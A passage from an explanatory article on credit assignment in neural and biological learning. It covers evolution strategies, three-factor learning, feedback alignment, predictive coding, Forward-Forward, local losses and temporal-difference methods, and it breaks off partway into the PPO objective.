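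So ES fine-tuning changes nearly every weight, as the theory predicts. But most of these changes have little effect on task performance, which the pessimistic prediction didn't account for. Hoy and colleagues tested this by moving the weights in a straight line from the ES solution to the GRPO solution. Accuracy didn't collapse anywhere along the line, even though the two updates were almost at right angles. A large model seems to have many directions in which its weights can move a long way before its answers get worse.

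Changes that have little effect on the task can still affect what the model does elsewhere. Training on the four tasks in sequence with ES reduced the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO raised it slightly, to 78.3%. On a test of following instructions, ES gained 2.2 points and GRPO lost 1.3. The researchers also measured how much the models' output probabilities shifted on other tasks, relative to the task being trained. The ratio was 0.53 for ES and 0.23 for GRPO, but it varied so much between the three ES runs that the difference is uncertain. Qiu and colleagues had found the opposite when they rewarded a model for short answers, with ES shifting the outputs less than GRPO at similar rewards. The side effects may depend on the task and on how long training continues.

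Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, found that the useful part of the change, as opposed to the sideways drift, doesn't come from copies that happen to score better than the model they came from. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles and on Countdown for 500 iterations, again with a population of 30. After the early part of training, all 30 perturbed copies were usually worse than the model they came from, yet that model kept improving. The same thing happened with a 60,000-parameter image classifier.

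Their explanation relies on how noise behaves in high dimensions. With billions of independent random numbers, every perturbation has almost exactly the same length. Once the model is fairly good, moving that far in a random direction lowers every copy's score by a similar amount. Normalising the scores subtracts this shared loss, and the remaining differences still contain information about which copies moved the right way along the gradient. To check this, Dailey and colleagues scored 300 random directions at several distances. Directions that did relatively well at a small distance tended to do relatively well at a large one, even where every copy scored worse than the original.

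Averaging then removes most of the damage. In their settings the learning rate was half of σ, so one update was about an eleventh as long as one perturbation. If the loss from moving sideways grows with the square of the distance, as it does in their simplified model, an update's sideways movement adds about 1/120 as much loss as a single copy's. The update still moves up to half as far along the gradient as a typical copy, and on average in the right direction. Moving the same distance towards only the best of the 30 copies also improved the model, but less than averaging did. Smaller perturbations produced some copies that beat the original, but training made much less progress because other noise obscured the differences in score.

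The noise doesn't just average out over time either. Even if the gradient pointed the same way for all 500 iterations, the useful movement would be only about 0.15% as long as the sideways drift, so the method depends on that drift doing little harm to performance.

That may be why a pretrained model matters so much. Qiu and colleagues suggest that their small population works because fine-tuning has a low intrinsic dimension, meaning that a few directions are enough to solve the task. When Sarkar and colleagues trained a small language model from scratch, a population of 2 did much worse than larger ones. With a population of 1,048,576, the model scored 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a conventional network trained by backpropagation (lower is better), but it took about 180 times as many GPU-hours and the two networks had different designs. Sarkar and colleagues also proved that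 the average ES update approaches the true gradient if the total length of the perturbations shrinks towards zero as models grow. The result concerns the average over infinitely many samples, so it can't explain why 30 samples are enough.

*Hyper-ES* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same geometry. Because practically every random direction is nearly at right angles to the useful one, it proposes searching only a small space built from directions already known to reduce the loss. That could well be more efficient, but the results above show that it isn't necessary.

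Populations smaller than thirty can also work. In *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, Cho and Han (2026) improved models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and question classification with a population of 2, though they don't claim that two is always enough. They had to switch off score normalisation because training with it collapsed or made the models worse. With two copies, normalisation turns any difference in score into +1 and −1, so a lucky answer to one question produces as large an update as a real improvement.

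### Dopamine and three-factor learning

The brain has a signal that looks like a broadcast score. Many dopamine neurons in the midbrain fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse. Neuroscientists call the difference between actual and expected reward a reward-prediction error, and the expected reward acts like the baseline in REINFORCE. Dopamine reaches large groups of neurons at once, so it can't indicate whether an individual neuron helped.

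In three-factor learning, each synapse supplies the missing detail. The first two factors are the activity of the neurons on either side of it. When they are active together in the right way, the synapse keeps a temporary mark, known as an eligibility trace, which fades over time. The third factor is the broadcast signal, which turns the mark into a lasting change:

change in synapse = learning rate × broadcast signal × eligibility trace

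The trace helps because a reward usually arrives well after the activity that led to it. If a trace fades by half every second, a reward three seconds later changes the synapse by an eighth as much as an immediate one.

Node perturbation has the same three-factor form, combining the input to a weight, the random fluctuation of the unit that weight feeds, and the change in the overall score. A brain could therefore follow a gradient on average using only dopamine and noisy neurons. Learning would be slow, though, because the noise in the gradient estimate grows with the number of neurons that fluctuate together.

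### Do neurons get their own teaching signals?

Backpropagation avoids this by giving each unit its own error. All the weights into a unit share that error, so a brain would need a separate signal for each neuron, but not necessarily for each synapse. In 2017 *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* proposed that these signals could arrive at the apical dendrites, branches far from the cell body that receive much of the feedback from higher areas in the cortex's main excitatory neurons. Most sensory input arrives on branches near the cell body, and this separation could keep the learning signals from mixing with the neuron's ordinary input.

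Testing the idea is hard because nobody knows which way a given neuron should change to improve an animal's behaviour. Valerio Francioni, Mark Harnett and their colleagues at MIT solved this by choosing the direction for each neuron themselves. As MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences described in March 2026, they used a brain-computer interface to connect eight to ten neurons in a mouse's brain to a display. The mouse got a sugary reward when one group of these neurons became more active and the other group became less active.

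Within a week, the mice learned to earn more rewards. This improvement alone wouldn't rule out a broadcast signal, because a three-factor rule can also push two neurons in opposite directions if their fluctuations affect the reward in opposite ways. So the researchers used fluorescent indicators to record activity in the dendrites and cell bodies of the same neurons each day. The dendrites of the two groups received opposing signals as the mice learned. When the researchers inhibited these signals, the mice failed to learn the task.

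This is good evidence that the cortex can send different teaching signals to different neurons. But it concerns only a few neurons with two artificial roles, and a signal with the right sign for each group contains much less information than the exact error that backpropagation calculates. The inhibition result is also ambiguous, because dendrites have other functions, and disrupting those could also prevent learning. Dopamine may still be important, since the brain could use a broadcast signal and neuron-specific signals together.

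The experiment also doesn't show how the cortex would calculate such signals. *Cellular and subcellular specialization enables biology-constrained deep learning* describes a simulated network in which each neuron's error is the difference between the excitation its dendrite receives from above and the inhibition it receives from neighbouring neurons. Ikemoto (2026), in *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks*, used noise instead. His artificial network measures how fluctuations in one unit affect the next layer, estimates the connecting weights from this, and uses the estimates to pass errors back. On part of a standard set of handwritten digits, networks with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation. The fluctuations resemble those in node perturbation, but the network compares each one with its effect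 on the next layer, which involves far fewer competing sources of noise than a score for the whole network.

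## Can a layer learn from its own signal?

Backpropagation sends errors back through the forward weights. To use it, a brain would need a second set of connections whose strengths exactly matched the forward ones, even as both changed. Stephen Grossberg called this the weight transport problem. Backpropagation also makes each layer wait for all later layers to compute their errors, so a computer cannot update the layers in parallel.

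Some alternatives keep a single loss on the network's output but change how its error reaches the hidden layers. Others give each layer its own loss, so no error has to travel between layers.

### Random feedback weights

Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, found that the backward weights don't have to match the forward ones. Take a linear network with one hidden layer, where W₀ holds the weights into the hidden layer, W holds the weights out of it, x is the input and e is the target minus the output. The two rules for the hidden layer are

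backpropagation: change in W₀ = learning rate × Wᵀ e xᵀ

feedback alignment: change in W₀ = learning rate × B e xᵀ

Here Wᵀ is the transpose of the forward matrix, and B is a fixed matrix of random numbers. The output weights learn the same way under both rules.

B is useful only if the signal Be lies within 90° of Wᵀe, the signal that backpropagation would send. With a random B, the angle between them starts at about 90°, so at first Be gives the hidden layer almost no guidance. The angle then shrinks because learning changes W until B works as feedback for it.

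A network with one hidden unit shows how a forward weight can come to match the sign of a fixed feedback weight. Let the output be w·w₀·x, with x = 1, a target of 1, w₀ = 0.5, w = −0.5 and a fixed feedback weight b = 1. The output is −0.25, so the error is 1.25. Since w is negative, w₀ should go down, but b has the wrong sign and pushes it up. With a learning rate of 0.1, w₀ rises to 0.625 and the output gets slightly worse, at −0.27. But w also rises, from −0.5 to −0.44, because its change is proportional to the error times the hidden activity, and both are positive. On the sixth step w becomes positive, like b, and from then on the feedback pushes w₀ in the right direction.

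Lillicrap and colleagues tested this explanation by training only W₀, then only W, then only W₀ again. By the third phase, errors sent through B had become useful to the hidden layer. On handwritten digits, feedback alignment reached a test error of 2.1%, against 2.4% for backpropagation, and it still reached 2.4% after the researchers removed half of the entries in W and B. The angle never fell to zero, so the method only approximates the gradient.

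In a deeper network, feedback alignment still passes the error back one layer at a time. Nøkland (2016), in *Direct Feedback Alignment Provides Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, sent the output error straight to every hidden layer through a separate random matrix:

error at layer l = (B_l × output error) × slope of the activation function at layer l

This removes the waiting, and it also works when all the forward weights start at zero, where backpropagation would send no error to the hidden layers. Nøkland reported test results almost as good as backpropagation's for fully connected networks, and zero training error even for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across an image. But fitting the training images is easier than recognising new ones, and *Align, then memorise* (2020) calls feedback alignment's failure on convolutional networks notorious. *Deep Learning With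 Asymmetric Connections and Hebbian Updates* adds that feedback alignment performs worse as networks get deeper.

In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) argue convincingly that a fixed feedback matrix can't give every layer the correct feedback in a network with more than one hidden layer, however well the forward weights adapt to it. The correct feedback for a layer depends on how each output would respond to a small change in each of the layer's units. With one hidden layer, this response is just the output weights, which are the same for every example. With more layers, it depends on which later units are active, so it differs from one example to the next.

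Their remedy attaches a small two-layer network to each hidden layer and trains it to predict the label from that layer's activity. The output error then goes back through this small network instead of a fixed matrix. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, collections of tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes. A 32-layer residual network, split into 16 parts that learned in parallel, got these accuracies:

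| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 92.2% | 68.0% |
| Direct feedback alignment | 60.6% | 15.2% |
| With the small networks | 81.5% | 50.5% |

In a shallower network, AlexNet, the same remedy matched backpropagation on CIFAR-100.

### Choosing the feedback from correlations

Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues (2026), in *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation*, replace the random matrix with one that each layer measures. In a classifier, they broadcast the output score δ, the predicted probabilities minus the right answer. If the predictions were as good as possible, nothing computed from the input could predict the remaining errors. So if a hidden unit's activity correlates with δ, it carries information that the output hasn't yet used properly.

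Each layer keeps a running estimate R of the correlations between its units and the entries of δ, and changes its weights to reduce them. In the simplest version the update is

change in w_ji = − learning rate × (Rδ)_j × slope at unit j × activity of unit i

This update has the three-factor form of the dopamine rule, but δ contains one number for each class, and R gives each unit its own combination of them. The method drops the part of the correlations' gradient that would have to travel back through the later layers. Its theory describes what an ideal solution looks like but doesn't prove that these updates will find one.

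On CIFAR-10, Uzun and colleagues reached 69.2% accuracy with this rule, compared with 65.3% for direct feedback alignment and 78.5% for backpropagation. Both gaps were larger on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, where the rule reached 28.3%, direct feedback alignment 17.5% and backpropagation 39.9%. Adding copies of the score weighted by the predicted probabilities raised the rule's accuracy to 70.0% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on Tiny ImageNet. A wide 20-layer residual network reached 75.9%, compared with 94.5% for the same network trained with backpropagation.

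### Settling before the weights change

In all of these methods the activities stay fixed while the error comes back. Predictive coding lets the activities move first. Each layer's activity x_l is free to differ from the value that the layer below predicts for it, and the difference is the layer's prediction error:

ε_l = x_l − W_{l−1} f(x_{l−1})

The network's energy is half the sum of all the squared prediction errors. During training, the algorithm fixes the input at the example and the output at the target. The hidden activities then settle to the values that give the lowest energy. Only after this do the weights change:

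change in x_l = γ × (−ε_l + f′(x_l) · W_lᵀ ε_{l+1}), repeated until it settles

change in W_l = learning rate × ε_{l+1} f(x_l)ᵀ

Here γ is a small step size. Both rules use only quantities from neighbouring layers. The weight transport problem remains because W_lᵀ appears in the settling rule, but forward and backward weights that start equal stay equal because both change by the same amount.

In *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) call this order of events prospective configuration, because the activities first move towards what they should be after learning. They claim it reduces interference. Their example is a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound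 but keep expecting the smell.

The example network has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, which predict a sound and a smell. It has no activation function, and all its weights equal 1. The input is 1, so both outputs are 1, but the target is 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Only the sound output has an error. To reduce it, backpropagation lowers the sound's weight and also the shared weight from the input to the hidden unit, so the smell output falls too.

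In predictive coding, the hidden activity first settles at 2/3, a compromise between the input's prediction of 1 and the two targets. At this activity the predicted smell is too low, which creates a positive error of 1/3 on an output that was correct before. The update therefore raises the smell's weight to compensate for the fall in the shared one. One step with a learning rate of 0.2 gives:

| | Before | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
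|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weight | 1 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Weight to sound | 1 | 0.80 | 0.91 |
| Weight to smell | 1 | 1 | 1.04 |
| Expected sound | 1 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| Expected smell | 1 | 0.80 | 0.97 |

Part of this advantage comes from predictive coding's smaller step. But if we raise its learning rate to about 0.5, so that the expected sound also falls to about 0.64, the expected smell is still about 0.93. The side effect is then a bit more than a third as large as backpropagation's.

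### When settling gives the true gradient

Accounts of how predictive coding relates to backpropagation seem to conflict. *Error Highways* (Mohammadi and Ororbia, 2026) repeats the standard result that a settled predictive coding network reproduces backpropagation's error signals. Song and colleagues say that a settled network learns differently from backpropagation.

The bear's network shows how both can be right. After settling, the hidden error of −1/3 follows backpropagation's formula, since it is the sum of the output errors, −2/3 and 1/3, each passed back through a weight of 1. But backpropagation would have started with output errors of −1 and 0, measured before the hidden activity moved. The updates agree only if the activities barely move from their original values.

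Equilibrium propagation keeps them close on purpose. Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced it in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016) for networks that settle by reducing an energy E. The network settles once with only the input fixed. It then settles again with the outputs nudged towards the target, where β sets how hard. The update compares the two states:

change in w = −(learning rate / β) × (∂E/∂w when nudged − ∂E/∂w when free)

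In the recurrent networks equilibrium propagation was designed for, the update depends on the product of the activities at the two ends of a connection, measured before and after the nudge. As the nudge strength β approaches zero, the update approaches the true gradient of the loss. Al Mubasher and Awad therefore class equilibrium propagation as exact in this limit and feedback alignment as approximate.

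When this rule is applied to the energy of the bear's network, β determines whether the weight changes resemble those of backpropagation or predictive coding. With β = 0.01, the hidden activity settles at 0.99, and the changes to the three weights are in the proportions −0.97, −0.97 and +0.01, close to backpropagation's −1, −1 and 0. As β grows, the hidden activity approaches 2/3, and the relative sizes of the changes approach those of predictive coding. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* (2026) presents a model of cortical circuits in which nudging strength has the same effect. The model learns like backpropagation when nudging is weak and learns from targets when it is strong.

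So a closer match to the gradient isn't always better. Following the true gradient gives the steepest fall in the loss for a small change in the weights, but it can move a correct output away from its target during training.

### Tests of prospective configuration

Song and colleagues measured interference as target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the change that would take them straight to the target. In random linear networks with 64 units per layer, backpropagation's alignment fell as they added layers, up to 25. Predictive coding's stayed much higher. They then compared the methods on several problems, tuning the learning rate separately for each method:

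- A 15-layer network learned to classify pictures of clothing from 60 examples per class. Its test error fell faster with predictive coding.
- A network alternated between two sets of five clothing classes every four updates, using the same five outputs for both. Predictive coding forgot less of the set it wasn't training on, and relearned faster.
- The researchers shuffled the meanings of five of the ten outputs every 64 passes through the data. This produced a particularly large advantage for predictive coding, which could change the outdated associations while preserving more of the others.
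- Predictive coding also did better when the weights changed after every single example, with less training data, on CIFAR-10, and on three simple control problems.

The networks for the clothing problems were small, mostly with 32 units per hidden layer. The researchers chose this size partly because large networks do so well on these pictures with any learning rule that differences between rules wouldn't show. Each update usually took about 60 settling steps, so learning in fewer updates doesn't necessarily mean learning in less time on an ordinary computer. The researchers hope that analogue hardware, where settling is a physical process, would remove most of that extra time.

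They also looked for signs of prospective configuration in people. In an earlier experiment, participants moved a stick to a target while something pushed it off course, in one direction when the background was blue and in the other when it was red. Later, some of them felt the "blue" push on a red background. This changed how they moved on the next blue trial, even though the background had been red when they learned.

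Backpropagation can't reproduce this in the researchers' model, because the hidden unit for the blue context is silent when the background is red, and the gradient for a silent unit's outgoing weights is zero. In predictive coding, the error at the output reactivates that unit while the network settles, so its weights can change. The match is suggestive, but many theories in which the brain works out its situation before it learns would predict the same behaviour.

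### Predictive coding in deep networks

A deep network takes a long time to settle. At the start, the only error is at the output, and it moves back one layer per step. Each step multiplies the error by the step size, which has to be small. With a step size of 0.1, the first correction to reach ten layers below the output is about ten billion times smaller than the original error, even if the weights don't shrink it further. If the computer stops before the network has settled, the early layers learn almost nothing.

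Mohammadi and Ororbia added direct connections, which they call error highways, from the output error to the hidden layers. At every settling step, each connected layer receives an extra nudge through a fixed random matrix, as in direct feedback alignment. They trained networks 128 units wide, with no forward shortcuts around any layer. The accuracies on handwritten digits were:

| Layers | Predictive coding | With error highways | Backpropagation |
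|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8% | 97.8% | 98.0% |
| 16 | 35.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| 32 | 13.4% | 95.6% | 97.1% |
| 128 | 12.8% | 95.8% | 95.0% |

When the researchers varied only the strength of the highways in a 64-layer network, accuracy rose from near chance to a wide plateau, then collapsed once the nudges became too strong. This is good evidence that the highways caused the improvement. The lack of forward shortcuts also matters. An earlier method trained predictive coding networks of more than 100 layers on the same digits, but its shortcuts could carry information past layers that had hardly learned.

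However, the 4-layer networks were the most accurate under every method, so the extra layers in this experiment made learning harder without improving accuracy. The nudge adds a random term to each layer's error, so the settled errors no longer follow backpropagation's formula. The highways ensure that a credit signal arrives, but they make it less accurate.

### A separate loss for each layer

The simplest way to avoid sending errors back is greedy layer-wise training. It trains the first layer on its own loss, freezes it, trains the second layer on the first one's output, and so on. For classification, the loss usually comes from a local classifier, a small output added to each layer to predict the label from that layer's activity. With local classifiers, all the layers can also train at the same time.

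A layer can do well on its own loss and still drop information that later layers need. Suppose a layer can pass on only two of three inputs, A, B and C. The right answer depends on whether A and B agree, and C matches the right answer 60% of the time. If the local loss is the cross-entropy of a linear classifier, the classifier can do no better with A and B than give each answer a probability of 50%. It can do slightly better with C, so the local loss favours keeping C and dropping A or B. But a later layer that received both A and B could compare them and be right every time. Backpropagation through that later layer can give credit to A and B together.

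Gated linear networks, which Joel Veness and colleagues at DeepMind developed, apply the idea to single neurons. Every neuron outputs its own probability p that the final answer is yes, using the probabilities q from the neurons in the layer below:

p = σ(w_c · logit(q))

The logit of a probability is the logarithm of its odds, and σ is the logistic curve, which turns the result back into a probability. Each neuron stores several lists of weights. A fixed gate looks only at the original input, for example at which side of a plane it falls on, and selects the list w_c. If y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, the update is

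change in w_c = − learning rate × (p − y) × logit(q)

Suppose two neurons in the layer below give probabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, and both selected weights are 1. The neuron multiplies their odds, which gives p = 0.78. If the answer is yes and the learning rate is 0.1, the two weights rise by 0.009 and 0.019. The weight lists that the gate didn't select don't change. For fixed inputs, this loss has no poor local minima, and the neuron doesn't need an error signal from the layer above.

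### The Forward-Forward algorithm

Geoffrey Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm, from 2022, replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass. One pass uses a positive example and the other a negative one. *Graph Neural Networks Go Forward-Forward* (2023) describes how this works for images: the algorithm writes the label into an unused corner of the picture, using the correct label for a positive example and a wrong label for a negative one. *Forward Learning of Graph Neural Networks* (2024) describes the objective, which is the same for each layer. The layer should have high goodness on positive examples and low goodness on negative ones, where goodness is the sum of the squared activities of its units:

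G = Σ_j a_j²

Wu, Liu and Chen (2026), in *The Price of Locality*, write the loss for one layer as

L = − log σ(G(positive) − θ) − log σ(θ − G(negative))

where θ is a threshold. Each layer follows the gradient of this loss with respect to its own weights only. For a layer of ReLU units, a positive example gives

change in w_ji = learning rate × (1 − σ(G − θ)) × 2 · a_j · x_i

For a negative example, −σ(G − θ) replaces the bracket in the expression. Suppose θ is 2 and two units have activities of 1 and 0.5 on a positive example, so G is 1.25. The bracket is then 0.68. With an input of 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the first unit's weight rises by 0.14 and the second's by 0.07.

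The bracket is a single number for the whole layer, so within a layer Forward-Forward is close to a broadcast method. It strengthens whatever was active on a positive example and weakens whatever was active on a negative one, in proportion to the activity.

A layer with high goodness also has a long activity vector, and the next layer could get high goodness just by copying that length. *HCL-FF* (2026) explains that the algorithm prevents this by scaling each layer's activities to unit length before passing them on. The same paper describes DeeperForward, a variant that trained a 17-layer convolutional network by using the average activity as the goodness and normalising more strictly.

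### Why Forward-Forward falls behind

In September 2026, Wu and colleagues published a mathematical analysis of the gap between Forward-Forward and backpropagation. They identify two problems.

One is that all the layers learn at the same time. A layer that improves for its current inputs may find that those inputs have changed at the next step, because the layers below have changed as well. Under their assumptions, any single layer would steadily approach its lowest possible loss if the others stayed still. When all of them move, the guarantee becomes

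average excess loss after k steps ≤ (shrinking factor)^k × starting excess + a constant

The constant doesn't shrink with more training, and it grows exponentially with how strongly each layer's output responds to its input. The researchers call it an error plateau.

But this is only an upper bound, so the true excess could be smaller, and the authors leave open whether the plateau is partly a product of their proof. The proof also assumes that the weights stay near their starting values, which is most plausible in very wide networks and may not hold through long training. The algorithm itself gives another reason to doubt the plateau. The first layer gets no signal from the others, so if it stopped changing, the second layer's inputs would stop changing too, and so on up the network.

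As evidence that the plateau is real, Wu and colleagues trained versions of a toy model with 2, 4, 8 and 16 layers. The excess loss fell quickly for about 1,000 steps, then more slowly near a level that depended on the number of layers. This supports their account, at least over the lengths of training they used.

The other problem is that deep layers can come to represent all inputs in nearly the same way. The paper measures this by comparing the normalised activities for every pair of inputs. If every pair is equally similar, the table of similarities has rank one, with all its rows the same, and no later layer can tell the inputs apart. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, the table approaches this state exponentially with depth. The main theorem assumes that the weights of different layers are independent random draws from the same distribution, so it doesn't directly apply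 to trained networks.

However, the form of the update makes the result plausible. Suppose a positive and a negative example produce nearly the same activities, with goodness near the threshold. Forward-Forward then strengthens the weights for one example and weakens the same weights by about the same amounts for the other, so the two updates nearly cancel. Backpropagation would compute different errors for the two examples because their correct outputs differ, and those errors could make their activities less similar.

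### What happens when layers share a gradient

The most informative experiment in *The Price of Locality* varied how far gradients could travel. The researchers took a 12-layer convolutional network, divided it into blocks and gave each block the Forward-Forward loss. Gradients passed freely within a block but not between blocks. They also measured the effective rank of the error signals, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which the errors push a layer. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

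| Blocks | Accuracy | Effective rank of the error signals |
|---|---|---|
| 12 blocks of 1 layer | 53.0% | 2.2 |
| 6 blocks of 2 | 58.1% | 5.1 |
| 4 blocks of 3 | 67.6% | 4.9 |
| 3 blocks of 4 | 72.2% | 5.1 |
| 2 blocks of 6 | 76.2% | 7.6 |
| 1 block of 12 | 78.7% | 8.0 |
| Ordinary backpropagation | 85.7% | 31.7 |

Accuracy rose with each increase in block length, gaining about 26 points between single layers and one block of 12 with the same type of loss. Training end to end on the labels instead of on goodness added the last 7 points, so that gain comes from the objective and not from unblocking gradients. Effective rank followed accuracy less closely, hardly changing between two and four layers per block while accuracy rose by 14 points.

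In another test, the researchers spread each update evenly over all its directions without changing its overall size. This raised Forward-Forward from 47.4% to 57.7% in a small network and barely helped backpropagation. Forward-Forward still trailed backpropagation by 21 points, so the narrow updates explain part of the problem but not most of it.

### How far local learning has scaled

Wu and colleagues trained ResNets with 18 to 56 layers on CIFAR-10. Backpropagation reached 95–96% accuracy. Methods that gave each layer a richer loss based on the labels scored 5 to 8 points lower, and Forward-Forward and its close relatives reached only 31–42%.

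Hua, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hebbian Learning with Global Direction*, came much closer to backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. A Hebbian rule strengthens a connection when the units at both ends are active together. Their method uses a Hebbian rule, with competition between units, to set the size of each weight's change. A 50-layer ResNet reached 73.1% with their method and 76.0% with backpropagation. They also trained a 1,202-layer network on CIFAR-10, but its accuracy of 87.0% was hardly better than the 86.7% they got with 20 layers.

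But the direction of each change comes from the sign of the backpropagated gradient, so the method still needs a full backward pass. On ImageNet, with a smaller network, a purely local Hebbian method got 26.1%, the version with gradient signs got 53.7% and backpropagation got 58.8%. The local part also helps. With the signs alone and equal-sized changes, a 20-layer network reached only 63.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 86.7% when the signs were combined with the local part. This is a strong result for coarse global feedback, but it is little evidence of how well layers can learn without any.

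Language models are a harder test, and far fewer results exist. Wu and colleagues trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, on web text, giving larger models proportionally more of it. They report perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words that the model is choosing between, so lower is better:

| Parameters | Backpropagation | Local classifiers | Forward-Forward |
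|---|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 138 | 166 | 516 |
| 30 million | 48 | 64 | 275 |
| 51 million | 39 | 54 | 256 |
| 124 million | 28 | 42 | 258 |

Forward-Forward stopped improving between the two largest sizes. Local classifiers kept improving, but the ratio of their perplexity to backpropagation's rose from 1.2 to 1.5. If that trend continued, local classifiers would fall further behind at useful sizes. The largest model here is only about as big as the smallest version of GPT-2, from 2019, and a single set of experiments can't rule out a better local loss.

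Al Mubasher and Awad similarly conclude from a broad survey that the largest demonstrated systems still learn from global gradients or close relatives of them. They suggest that hardware is partly responsible, because common chips handle large, regular calculations better than scattered local updates. This may help explain why researchers have put less effort into local methods, but it can't explain the perplexities in the table, which come from models of the same size trained on the same amount of text.

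### Local updates and shared functions

A layer that learns from its own signal can still change the outputs of later layers, because locality only limits where an update gets its information. Suppose the first layer multiplies its input by 1 and the second multiplies the result by 2, so an input of 3 gives 6. If a local update changes the first weight to 1.1, the output becomes 6.6 even though the second layer's weight is still 2. Any update to the first layer affects every function that uses it, whichever loss produced the update.

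Isolating the layers can even make this worse, because a layer then can't adjust for how the others are about to change. Predictive coding preserved the smell of salmon better because the activities responded to both outputs before any weight changed. In the block experiment, accuracy also rose as more layers coordinated through a shared gradient.

The gates in a gated linear network protect some of what it has learned, and they would do so under a global loss too. If two inputs select different weights in a neuron, training on one doesn't change the weights used for the other. If they select the same weights, the neuron's local loss doesn't prevent training on one from overwriting what was learned from the other. A change in one neuron's prediction also still changes the inputs to the neurons above it.

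## Which steps in a sequence of actions get the credit?

Temporal credit assignment is the problem of determining which earlier actions led to a reward, such as which move lost a chess game. It arises whenever an agent (a program that takes actions) gets its reward late.

The smallest useful example is a chain of three states, A, B and C. The agent starts in A, moves to B and then to C, and gets its only reward, which is 1, when it leaves C. For each state it stores a value V, an estimate of the total reward still to come. All three values start at zero.

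Monte Carlo learning waits for the end of the episode. It then moves the value of every visited state towards the return G, the total reward that actually followed:

change in V(s) = learning rate × (G − V(s))

Temporal-difference (TD) learning updates after every step. It compares the value of the old state s with the reward r from that step plus the value of the new state s′:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

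change in V(s) = learning rate × δ

The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, the values of A, B and C develop like this:

| After episode | Monte Carlo | One-step TD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.75, 0.75, 0.75 | 0, 0.25, 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.875, 0.875, 0.875 | 0.125, 0.5, 0.875 |

Monte Carlo learning credits all three states, A, B and C, after one episode. TD learning credits only C, because A and B led to states whose values were still zero. In the second episode some of C's value passes back to B, and in the third some reaches A. In a chain of 100 states, the first state would get no credit until the hundredth episode.

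TD learning has a compensating advantage when rewards depend on luck. Suppose the agent has been in C a hundred times and got the reward half the time, so V(C) is 0.5. It now reaches C from a new state, D, and gets no reward. Monte Carlo learning moves V(D) toward 0, while TD learning moves it toward 0.5, which is much closer to the true value. But if V(C) were still at its starting value of zero, TD learning would pass that error on to V(D). TD estimates therefore have lower variance than Monte Carlo estimates but, unlike them, are biased for as long as the stored values are wrong.

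### Between one step and the whole episode

Eligibility traces allow anything between these extremes. Each state keeps a trace, much like the fading mark on a synapse in three-factor learning. At every step the algorithm multiplies all traces by γλ and adds 1 to the trace of the current state. Every state then learns from the same error:

change in V(s) = learning rate × δ × trace of s

With λ = 0.5, the traces of C, B and A are 1, 0.5 and 0.25 when the reward arrives, so the first episode raises their values by 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Setting λ to 0 gives one-step TD learning, and setting it to 1 gives the Monte Carlo result in this example.

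Q-learning, from Chris Watkins's 1989 thesis, stores a value Q for each action in each state:

change in Q(s, a) = learning rate × (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))

The maximum is over all the actions a′ that the agent could take next. Suppose the agent can also give up in B and get nothing, and it sometimes does this to explore. A Monte Carlo update would then count that result against the earlier move from A. Q-learning credits that move with the value of the best action in B, whichever action the agent took. The maximum has its own bias, though, because it tends to pick value estimates that are too high by chance.

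### From values to advantages

To improve its behaviour, an agent needs to know which actions were better than usual. The advantage measures this:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2015, calculates it from TD errors, working backwards from the end:

A_t = δ_t + γλ · A_{t+1}

Suppose a language model solves a problem in three steps. Its chance of success is 0.3 before the first step, 0.3 before the second and 0.9 before the third, and it gets the answer right. With γ = 1, the TD errors are 0, 0.6 and 0.1, and the advantages are:

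| λ | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

If the values are accurate, λ = 0 correctly gives the second step most of the credit and the first step none. With λ = 1, the first step gets 0.7 for an improvement that came later. But each advantage is then the final reward minus the value before the step, so a wrong value acts only as a poor baseline, which adds noise but not bias.

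### PPO and GRPO

When a language model writes an answer, each action is the choice of the next token, a word or piece of a word. The state is all the text so far, and the reward usually comes after the last token. As in REINFORCE, training multiplies the gradient of each token's log probability by that token's advantage.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses each batch of answers for several updates and limits how far they can go. Let ρ be the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote the answer. PPO maximises the average over tokens of

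min(ρ · A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

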